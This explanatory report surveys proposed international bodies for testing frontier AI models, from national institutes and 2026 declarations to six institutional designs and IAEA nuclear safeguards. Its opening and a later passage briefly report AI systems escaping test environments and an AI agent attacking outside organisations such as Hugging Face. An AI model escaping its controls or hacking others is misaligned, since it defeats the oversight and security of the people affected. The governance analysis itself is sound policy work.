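# International institutions for testing frontier AI: proposed designs, precedents and limits

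## What an international testing institution would do, and what exists today

An international testing institution for artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed body that would run, order or certify tests of the most capable AI systems on behalf of many states. Heads of government, scientists and company executives asked for different parts of such a body at a series of meetings in autumn 2026, a few months after AI systems had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. The United States, home to several of the leading developers, rejected global control of AI outright.

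Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model consists of weights, the many numbers that training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer is the company or other body that trains a model and holds its weights. Some developers keep their models closed, which means they hold the weights on machines they control and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Nobody can undo such a release, because anyone may already have downloaded a copy.

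An evaluation is a structured test of a model. It may measure what the model can do, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a bank's software, or what it tends to do when it works unsupervised. It may also test the model protections, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring a developer uses to prevent misuse. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability with tools, prompts and computing time. A low score after weak elicitation is poor evidence that a determined attacker would get no further. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before a developer releases the model to outside users. For an open-weight model, this is the last chance for a test result to keep the weights out of circulation, whereas the developer of a closed model can still withdraw access if a later test finds a problem.

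Suppose an American company has finished a closed model with strong cyber capability and wants to release it in 30 days. Someone should presumably test it first, but who would do the testing, what standard would they use, and how would the test affect the release date?

### Four separate jobs

Proposals for "international testing" often merge four jobs that need different staff, powers and money.

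Setting standards means deciding in advance what testers must measure, how hard they must try and which results count as alarming. For the cyber model, a standard might fix the attack tasks it must attempt, the tools it gets and the computing time it may use. Setting standards takes expertise and a lot of negotiation, but little or no access to any company's unreleased model.

Running the tests takes much more: the model itself, a secure place to run it, and people who know how real attackers work. The tests also have to be finished within the 30 days.

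Checking that others have run the tests is closer to auditing. The checker would want to confirm that the testers examined the version about to go on sale, not an earlier one, had the access they claim, and didn't leave out unfavorable results. Reading the logs and repeating a sample of the tests might be enough.

Someone then has to decide what follows, which could be release, delay, stronger protections, sale to vetted customers only, or just a published report. Making that decision binding requires legal power over the company, and an international body has only as much of that power as states give it.

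One institution could do several of these jobs, but if its test scores can block a company's product, the company will pressure the testers over every score, and its government probably will too. A body that only writes standards avoids most of that pressure, but it cannot tell whether anyone follows them.

### Who tests frontier models now

At the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in late 2023, Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, said that until then only the developers of frontier AI models had tested them for safety. He argued that companies should not "mark their own homework" (UK government, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*). The summit's statement on testing, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), set out a division of labour that has largely lasted. The participants were ten states, the European Union and companies including OpenAI,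 Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft; China was not among them. They agreed that developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests. Each government also accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in its own country, under its own law. Governments planned to share the outcomes with countries where people would use the model, when it was safe to do so.

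This puts the US government in a position to learn about the cyber model before other governments do. Those governments are still responsible for protecting their citizens, but they rely largely on what the US government or the company chooses to tell them about the model before its release.

Britain used the summit to launch a national institute, meaning a government body that evaluates frontier AI. It is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart started as the US AI Safety Institute; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its parent agency, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and dropped the word "safety", as MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* recounts. In May 2026 CAISI, as the American body is known, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release.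 By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. (Canada's institute has the same initials and is a separate organisation.)

The national institutes formed a network in 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Apart from joint testing exercises, the network's work in 2026 has mostly concerned evaluation methods. Members met in Seoul in July and completed their first guide to best practice for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models built by others. The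 guide covers how to choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), make settings and scoring rules comparable between evaluations, gradually improve elicitation, and keep records. Individual institutes also contributed papers. The Canadian institute argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding hazardous test data, and the French institute discussed how to choose tests when time, computing power and access are limited.

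The network sets standards by recommendation. It gives its members a common vocabulary and a place to compare methods, which is useful groundwork for any larger body, but AISI describes no power to make a developer submit a model or to delay a release.

AISI's account does not mention a shared international site for testing frontier models, and neither do the two declarations that groups of governments issued in September and November 2026. Such a site may still exist, but the September declaration includes a request that states explore creating an institution, which suggests that no working one was available. The nearest alternatives have other purposes. The British government called its institute a "global hub" in 2023, but it is a national body. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, promised the UN General Assembly a global AI hub in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *World leaders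 call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), but he meant it for problems such as climate change and food security.

### The case for testing internationally

The argument for going beyond national institutes has four premises:

1. A frontier model can do harm far from the country in which its developer sits.
2. Few states can test such a model themselves.
3. States that can test it will repeat much of the same work if each does so separately.
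4. States have reason to doubt the results of one another's institutes.

If all four hold, a body that many states control together could run or vouch for one set of tests for all of them, at lower total cost and with more credibility than any single government.

Officials broadly agree that harm from AI crosses borders. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said that a couple of places may develop the models, but "the risk can travel anywhere" (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said yes when asked whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency.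 Cross-border harm is at least as direct an argument for liability rules and national powers to cut off access as it is for joint testing.

The network's membership gives a rough measure of testing capacity. Its ten members cover 35 of the UN's 193 countries, counting every EU member state, but membership alone does not show that an institute can test a frontier model. Gill said that many countries lack the means to test models developed elsewhere. He added that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, though these teams respond to attacks rather than test models. But some testing has to be local. A UN scientific panel pointed out in November that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, a problem that a central laboratory would struggle to find by itself.

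The burden of duplicated testing is inferred rather than measured. If five institutes each want their own assessment of the cyber model within 30 days, the company must support five teams, and five governments must find specialists from the same small pool. Some repetition is useful because a second team may catch what the first missed, but it is wasteful if all five teams run the same routine tests and none has time for unusual ones.

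The claim that governments would distrust each other's institutes is also partly an inference, but the institutes' mandates make it a reasonable one. CAISI says one purpose of its agreements is to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". MeriTalk reported that NIST runs a consortium whose tasks include promoting American AI technology. A foreign government could reasonably ask whether such an agency would publicise a flaw in an American product as readily as one in a Chinese product, and the US government could ask the same about an institute in Beijing.

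The argument depends on how deep this distrust goes. If states trusted one another's institutes, they could accept each other's tests or certificates in place of their own, an arrangement called mutual recognition, and no new body would have to run tests. States that trusted nobody would not believe an international laboratory's results either, particularly if it were on a rival's territory. An international tester is most useful between these extremes, where governments doubt each other but would accept a procedure that all of them can watch.

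A practical objection is that national bodies already test frontier models, and a global body would do it more slowly. CAISI has completed 40-odd evaluations, including some of unreleased models, without needing a treaty. UN diplomacy is slower. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that discussion of autonomous weapons there goes back to 2013. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit of November 2026, states extended their negotiations on the subject to 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Goldberg treats the diplomacy of military AI as different from that of AI governance in general, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a company with a 30-day schedule is not going to wait for a UN vote.

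The objection is strong against an institution that would test every model itself or need unanimity to act. It is much weaker against one that writes standards before a model arrives, or checks afterwards how a national institute tested it, because neither job has to fit into the 30 days. The objection also doesn't address the needs of a country like Barbados, which has no claim on CAISI's results. In July 2026, speaking about protecting children from AI, the president of the UN General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, suggested a middle course in which groups of countries could act together without waiting for all 193 members to agree on a structure (Donmez 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

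### The calls of 2026

Baerbock was speaking in Geneva at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew representatives of 170 countries. Over the following months the requests became more specific.

On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders put their names to it at launch, representing 20 states and the European Commission; by 20 November, Global Issues reported, the count had reached 32 states and the Commission. They made three demands:

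- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and see that countries in every region can draw on trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

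The proposed institution would set standards and help with checking. The call does not ask it to run tests, and the only task it gives the institution when a model crosses a threshold is to convene governments. The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

The next day President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any move towards what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Xinhua reported. On 23 September the Security Council heard from scientists and executives, several of whom wanted more international coordination than Trump did. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarised their requests. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks.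 Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further and asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and confirm that others keep their commitments. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a shared definition of AI incidents and a common way to report them. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which an AI agent had attacked in July, proposed requiring developers to share full records of what their agents do. In Xinhua's account, none of the four asked for an international body with power over releases.

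The next call came from Paris on 9 November, at a meeting that President Macron hosted. In the full text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They leave oversight with national authorities and do not propose a new testing institution. Developers promise to build in ways of shutting their models down. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company could sign and still turn a particular tester away. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces a version whose list of urgent priorities runs from transparency to risk management.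 The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text add "verification" to that list.

Counts of the signatories vary by source and date. The Canadian list has six states and ten companies, and the Dutch list, a day later, has nine states and nine companies. Global Issues gave 17 states and ten developers on 20 November, and three days later Macron claimed 18 leaders of states and governments and 11 AI leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when Stanciuc (2026) reported on the meeting in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc also noted that the text sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it lacked force. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration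 on AI safety and security*, it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

If the company with the cyber model is one of the signatories, it may have given a qualified promise to accept outside evaluators. Its government has made no such promise, either in Paris or in the Norwegian-Finnish call.

The last meeting of the series took place in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", backed by independent oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said before the meeting, adding that countries would use it to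 build up their own national arrangements. According to WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, Guterres told the summit that he was not assuming one model for every country, and that he wanted comparable assessments and more capacity to test AI locally.

The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of the processors that run AI models. Berliner Zeitung described the outcome as a political appeal without firm funding and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

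## Choosing the form of the institution: the designs proposed so far

Researchers published detailed designs for international AI institutions well before the calls of autumn 2026. The 2025 review *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites proposals as different as a framework convention, a worldwide cap on computing power, and a consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI. The six designs below differ mainly in who examines a model: a national regulator, an international staff, or a laboratory that also does research or builds models.

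One way to compare the designs is to apply each to the example of the American company with the cyber model. In this example, the company trained the model in the United States, keeps the weights there, and plans to sell access to customers worldwide on day 30. A design works here if somebody outside the company examines the model before that day and a bad result can delay the release. Some designs provide for the examination but have no way to delay the release.

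### Certifying states instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) leaves model testing to national regulators and proposes an international body to check the regulators. This International AI Organization would agree minimum standards with them and then certify jurisdictions, in practice states, rather than companies or models. To be certified, a jurisdiction would have to put the standards into law and be able to enforce them. The design borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which judges how well countries fight money laundering by checking whether their systems achieve 11 defined outcomes.

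Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of standards, in which each state would license models whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ operations, and the firms that train them. It would also license larger data centres, perhaps those with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Before training a model, a firm would tell its regulator what data and hardware it meant to use. The firm or a third party would evaluate the risks, and the regulator would control how the firm made the finished model available. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms.

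Small states may be unable to run a regulator of this kind, so the organisation would offer to monitor firms for any state that asked. The home state would still impose the penalties. A group of like-minded states could pay to set up the organisation without a treaty. Trager and colleagues note that states monitor elections through the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, which has no founding treaty either. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter statement of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could begin alone. It excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

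If the United States held a certificate, its regulator would have known about the cyber model since before training began, and the last 30 days would only be the final stage of a longer process. The international organisation would never see the model. It would check whether the regulator was doing its job at its next assessment of the United States, so it could easily miss a single lenient decision.

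If the United States stayed outside the system, the certified states could refuse goods and services that depend on American AI. That would be drastic, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods. They would strengthen the system by making such import bans a condition of certification, so that a state would have to act deliberately to avoid enforcing them. The same rule makes the system brittle, because if a few key markets left, others could follow.

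Critics might also worry that the staff of an international organisation would learn how the leading companies train their models and pass this on to rivals. Trager and colleagues answer that officials of the company's own country would deal with the company, so the organisation's staff would have much less opportunity to learn its methods. Writing standards would still carry some risk, because the organisation needs some technical knowledge to do it. For instance, it has to know roughly how efficient the best training methods have become to decide how much computation should trigger scrutiny. A government could protect such knowledge by recommending a standard without giving the technical reason, but the recommendation would then probably carry less weight.

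### An inspectorate for companies and data centres

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets standards for nuclear material and sends inspectors to check that states follow them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar International AI Agency that would develop standards, monitor compliance, and help more countries benefit from frontier AI. Unlike the certifying body proposed by Trager and colleagues, it would look at individual companies and computing facilities, though Belfield considers this a difference of degree.

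Belfield proposes that the agency grow out of existing institutions in five stages. National institutes first evaluate a new generation of models. They then build secure ways to share data and methods, and governments turn the results into common standards at AI summits. In the fourth stage, the agency begins monitoring, mostly through documents. It would check whether a company had published the safety policy it promised, notified its regulator of a new model and given outside assessors access. It could later monitor data centres remotely by sending a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would answer late, and the auditor would learn nothing about what the chip was computing. The fifth stage adds visits to data centres, chiefly to confirm that nobody has tampered with the monitoring features on the chips.

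In this design, national regulators have the power to stop a release. They could require the company to run more tests, add protections or train the model further before selling it. The agency's own sanction applies to states. Members would withhold the most advanced chips from any state that did not meet the agency's standards.

Under these national rules, regulators would check the cyber model twice, first when the company announced the training run and submitted a risk assessment, and again before release. In the last 30 days, the international agency would add little beyond confirming that both checks had happened. Its remote monitoring can reveal a large training run, but it cannot show that the finished model is able to break into a bank. If the US government approved the release in breach of the agency's standards, the threat to withhold chips would do little to deter it, because the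 United States leads the export controls behind that threat and is one of the few countries that dominate the supply chain.

Belfield counted a US executive order among the foundations of the regime, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Belfield also expected monitoring to be a light burden because he thought frontier models would arrive in big jumps every one to two years. CAISI's 40-odd evaluations by May 2026 suggest a busier schedule, even if several covered versions of the same model.

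Companies have good reason to fear that inspectors will expose trade secrets. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason. He proposes that inspectors visit only the largest clusters of chips and examine only a random sample of the hardware. Others reject the comparison with nuclear material because software is intangible. Belfield replies that the data centres used for training are physical.

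Membership is a harder problem. Including China would reduce the risk that either it or the US undercuts the other on safety. But Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely, because of US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. Such an agency could not assure its members that Chinese models were safe, or assure China that American models were.

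### A joint laboratory

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) propose an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the fusion project ITER. CERN lets many states share equipment that few could afford alone. The AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers, engineers and a large supply of computing power, and would obtain models through agreements with their developers. Its researchers would work on making AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse, which includes finding better ways to evaluate them.

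Ho and colleagues expect the American and British governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups to start the project together, with more members joining later so that other countries take its findings seriously. The participants would share the cost and publish results that bear on safety. They could jointly own commercially useful inventions or license them cheaply to member states.

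The level of access the researchers need depends on the work. They can develop evaluations or attack a model's protections by sending it ordinary queries over the internet. They need the weights to study a model's internal workings, but Ho and colleagues point out that an older, less sensitive model may be enough for that.

The company might let the project's researchers try the cyber model during the 30 days. If they found that it could take over a hospital network unaided, they could warn the company and the US government, but neither would have to act. The company could also refuse them access, and nothing in the design would then stop the release. The project would probably be more useful earlier, developing the attack tasks that CAISI or another tester later gave the model. Ho and colleagues assign setting standards, and possibly monitoring compliance, to a separate institution, which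 they call the Advanced AI Governance Organization.

Ho and colleagues raise two difficulties with a joint laboratory. A prestigious laboratory could draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how developers build new models and influence the work directly. Joint appointments would reduce this problem. Researchers with deep access could also copy the weights or work out how to reproduce the model, which gives companies a strong reason to refuse access. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting membership and dividing up sensitive information, but they leave open whether a joint laboratory is the best way to advance safety research.

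People also use the phrase "CERN for AI" for laboratories that would build frontier models, not just study them. Belfield outlines a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would begin with a pilot project and gradually take over frontier training runs. He argues that otherwise only the richest companies and states could pay for these runs, since a single one in 2030 might need five gigawatts of power. A government that joined would see a model during training, well before any 30-day countdown. But it would also own part of the project whose models it was supposed to judge, so the partnership is a weak candidate for an independent tester.

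### One laboratory with a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the most restrictive design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. A single institution would develop advanced AI, and everyone else would be banned from doing so. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term without an agreed definition that often means systems able to outperform people at most economically valuable work.) They argue that testing a finished model is too late because a system might acquire dangerous abilities during training, so they want people who can watch the training and abort it.

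The ban would apply to training runs above a computation limit, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting at 10²⁴ operations. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger jobs and would verify one another's enforcement. In the longer term, they would also track advanced chips and keep them from states outside the agreement. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue as before.

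The consortium would keep its sensitive computers behind an air gap, with no connection to outside networks. Hausenloy and colleagues mention Singapore as a possible location because it has technical expertise and good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Staff would undergo background checks, work in separate compartments and face prison for disclosing secrets. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, describe the same institution and add regular tests of its security. The consortium would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and build more capable ones only after proving these safe. If it could not prove this, it would stop building and wait for new evidence.

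If such a treaty had been in force and the training run had exceeded its limit, the company could not lawfully have trained the cyber model, and there would have been no release date to decide. However, a company with its own data centres might evade a rule that cloud providers enforce, and a ban on training does not by itself settle what happens to existing models. Under the suggested limit, those models would have been a large problem from the start. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the limit.

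Training methods also improve, so a company could eventually build a model with the same cyber skills while staying under the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time. They answer the objection that a single laboratory would stifle research by saying that the consortium could consist of a few coordinated laboratories, fewer than ten, though this would be somewhat less secure. They set aside whether states would agree to any of this. The path they consider plausible starts with bans in the United States and a few other countries, which a treaty would later join together. Even those first bans look unlikely after President Trump's speech to the General Assembly in September 2026.

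The proposal is still useful to someone designing a more modest body because it identifies a weakness that the other designs share to some degree. When testing happens shortly before release, someone inside or outside the company may already have stolen or misused the model.

### A network whose members accept each other's tests

National institutes already compare methods through NAAIMES, the network described above. The next step would be for them to recognise each other's test results, which would not require giving a new organisation access to the model.

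Belfield describes how the network of institutes could in effect create a common standard. The institutes would agree on the steps of a good evaluation for a given risk, and each government would then write those steps into its own rules. Institutes could also specialise, for example with one studying biological risks and another the internal workings of models. An early agreement between the British and American institutes provided for staff exchanges and at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. Belfield argues that companies would welcome further cooperation because it would spare them duplicate tests.

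This arrangement suits the 30-day schedule best. CAISI would test the cyber model in the United States, with whatever access the company granted, and send its findings to the other institutes. Each government would keep paying for its own institute.

The weakness is that all members depend on a single set of tests. If CAISI spent too little effort on elicitation and missed the model's most dangerous skill, every member that accepted the result would make the same mistake. Members would also need to know how CAISI reached its conclusion, and the company or the US government might object to sharing the details. A bad result would have no automatic effect, and each government would decide how to respond under its own law. Once the US government had let the model go on sale, a British or Japanese regulator could at most restrict it in its own market. Countries without an institute, such as Barbados,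 would gain little.

Belfield responds to the lack of enforcement by treating the network as only a stage on the way to his international agency. A designer who wants to stop at the network could instead add safeguards against weak tests. Members might let a second institute repeat a random sample of each evaluation, or accept results only from institutes that had passed a review by the others. Both would take time, but an institute could undergo the review before any particular model arrived for testing.

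### An industry-funded body under one government

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 a testing body backed by one government, funded by industry and open to foreign models. He based the design on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Firms that trade securities with the public generally have to join Finra and pay its fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

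A body modelled on Finra could pay the salaries that AI and cyber security specialists command, which government institutes often cannot. It could also discipline its members directly, as Finra can by fining, suspending or expelling firms. If the US government backed the body and made membership compulsory, the company with the cyber model would have to submit it for testing and could not simply ignore a bad result. If membership were voluntary, the company could release the model without approval and lose only the customers who insisted on approval.

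The obvious concern is that companies would pay for and help run the organisation that judges their products. Trager and colleagues treat capture by industry as a constant danger for standards bodies, and describe how the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, guards against it. The council divides its general assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so that businesses cannot outvote everyone else. An AI body could give similar weight to consumer groups, independent scientists and the operators of hospitals or power grids.

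A testing body that answered to Washington would do less to reassure other governments. A foreign developer could submit its model, but its government would have no say over the body. ICANN, the private American non-profit that manages the internet's domain names, has a similar problem. Trager and colleagues consider it effective, but several states have long complained that they have too little influence over its decisions. A Chinese developer would also have reason to be cautious if the test required it to hand over its model's weights to an organisation under American law.

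### Comparing the designs

The table compares the designs on the practical questions. The column for the industry-funded body follows Finra's model where Hassabis's outline does not settle a question. The last row assumes that the United States takes part.

| | Certification of states | Inspectorate | Joint laboratory | Monopoly laboratory | Network with mutual recognition | Industry-funded body |
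|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Firms or third parties, under a national regulator | National institutes; the agency checks compliance | The laboratory's researchers | The consortium's staff | One member's institute on behalf of all | The body's staff |
| **Where** | Developer's country | Developer's country, with later visits to data centres | At the laboratory or remotely | One isolated site, perhaps in Singapore | Usually the developer's country | Country of the backing government |
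| **Access to the model** | Set by the national regulator | Up to the weights for national testers; data on chip use for the agency | By agreement, from queries to weights | Complete, because the consortium builds the model | Whatever the developer gives the institute | Whatever the rules require of members |
| **Under whose law** | National law that meets international standards | National law, plus an agreement on chips | Agreements with developers | A treaty and national bans | The law of each member | The law of the backing government |
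| **Who pays** | Founding states | Member states, if it follows the IAEA | The participants together | Member states | Each government for its own institute | Industry |
| **Who may join** | States that meet the standards | Probably US allies, without China | A few governments, companies and civil society groups at first | All states, with tighter limits on who does the research | States with an institute | Developers, including foreign ones |
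| **After a bad result** | The regulator acts; a lax state can lose its certificate and trade | The regulator can delay release; a lax state can lose access to chips | The researchers report it | The consortium stops work | Each government decides for its own market | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| **The cyber model** | Stops if the US regulator is strict | Stops if US law requires approval before release | Can go on sale | Illegal to train above the limit | Tested in time, but Washington decides | Stops if membership is compulsory |

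None of the six designs could examine the cyber model before release if both the company and the US government refused. The certifying body and the inspectorate could penalize refusal through trade measures, but these would hurt the United States months or years later, and would also hurt the states imposing them. A proposal that claims greater power should therefore explain how it would get access.

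Most of the people who proposed these forms expect them to be combined. For a model with a 30-day schedule, the most practical combination is probably a national institute that runs the tests, a network that agrees the methods, and a small international body that periodically checks the institute. The international staff would need the right to see old test records and repeat some of the work, because a sceptical government would have little reason to trust a certificate based on an institute's own description of its methods. They would not need to handle the weights of every new model or reach a decision within the 30 days.

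### The positions of Amodei, Altman and China

The heads of two other leading companies also favoured institutions with a strong American core in 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. An AI equivalent would be the national regulator that Trager and colleagues and Belfield assume, and the cyber model would need its approval. It could also have influence abroad. The FAA assesses whether other countries meet ICAO's standards and can keep their airlines out of the United States if they do not. Amodei also asked the Security Council for systems that let states verify one another's commitments, which would need something like the inspectorate or the certifying body in addition to a national agency.

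Sam Altman of OpenAI favoured a forum led by the United States. This is closest to the network design, and it would fit the common standards for measurement that he requested at the Security Council. He had earlier supported a more formal institution. Ho and colleagues list a 2023 proposal by Altman and two OpenAI colleagues among those for an international organisation that would set standards and might monitor compliance. A forum of like-minded countries could start sooner, but Ho and colleagues warn that such groups can find it harder to bring in other states later.

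China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its seat. Chinese officials presented it as a way to coordinate rules and spread the benefits of AI, especially to developing countries. Those aims are closer to the standards and benefit-sharing in Belfield's agency than to the testing of unreleased models. The organisation could help a country like Barbados train its own testers, but it would need the consent of the company or the US government to examine the American cyber model before release.

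An American-led forum and a Chinese-led organisation might be able to use each other's results without merging. In aviation, China recognises foreign flight-crew licences if the requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Two AI organisations could adopt a similar rule for evaluations, provided they first agreed on minimum standards and each could check whether the other was meeting them.

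## What nuclear inspection can and cannot teach

The inspectorate described above is modelled on the IAEA, which is based in Vienna and reports to the UN. President Eisenhower proposed such an agency in December 1953, and its statute took effect in 1957. Belfield notes that the earliest inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which requires most states to accept IAEA inspections, took effect in 1970. In 1997 the agency's governing board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors much wider access. The main treaty thus came 17 years after the proposal, and the powers that inspectors now regard as normal came another 27 years later.

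### Verification and advice are different jobs

The IAEA does two jobs that people often confuse. Under safeguards, it verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In safety, which means preventing accidents, it mostly advises.

The agency publishes safety standards, and each government decides whether to write them into its own law. A government can also invite a team of foreign specialists to review a power plant or the national regulator, but it can ignore their recommendations. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which states negotiated after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and brought into force in 1996, adds some peer pressure. Every three years, each member reports on the safety of its nuclear power plants, and the other members send questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. The convention provides for no inspectors and no penalties. After the Fukushima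 accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment on upgrading existing plants, but the members settled for a non-binding declaration in 2015.

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, the Pope and a number of academics and companies called for an "IAEA for AI". Belfield, who lists these calls, says none came with a substantive plan. Most people who use the phrase have inspectors in mind, but much of what they want the inspectors to do is safety work rather than safeguards. Belfield also mixes the two when he compares an agreed method for evaluating AI models to "IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety". The agency assesses safety with its safety standards, and national regulators enforce the rules.

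For the American cyber model, the safety questions are whether it would help a criminal break into a bank and whether its protections are good enough. In the nuclear field, a national regulator would answer such questions, and the IAEA would at most advise the regulator. A safeguards question would be whether the United States had trained or released a model that it had promised not to. An institution designed to answer safeguards questions needs inspectors with legal rights. One that deals only with safety can start with standards and invited reviews, but it has to accept that some governments will ignore it.

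### How a safeguards inspection works

Nuclear inspection begins with an agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a state. Each member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons has to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. By 30 June 2025, the IAEA had agreements in force with 191 states, though some cover only particular facilities.

The state then declares its nuclear material and facilities and sends the agency the facilities' designs. It must also keep a national system of accounts for the material, based on plant operators' records.

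The accounts work like those of a warehouse. For each part of a plant, inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a store opened the year with 1,000 kg of nuclear material, received 200 kg, shipped 150 kg and now holds 1,048 kg, 2 kg is missing. Some difference is normal because nobody can measure material perfectly, but measurement error is a serious weakness at large plants. With an uncertainty of 1 per cent, a plant handling 8,000 kg of plutonium a year could lose 80 kg without the accounts proving the loss. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

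The agency judges how much missing material matters using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It also sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect a loss. The time limit is shorter for material that a state could quickly turn into a bomb, such as highly enriched uranium. At least 20 per cent of the atoms in this uranium are uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction.

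| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Inspectors visit the plants to count containers, weigh material, measure its radiation and check the seals. They also take samples of material and wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up microscopic particles. The agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, analyse the samples and cloths with partner laboratories in member states. The agency codes the samples so that a partner laboratory does not know which country they came from. A single particle can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium further than its operator declared.

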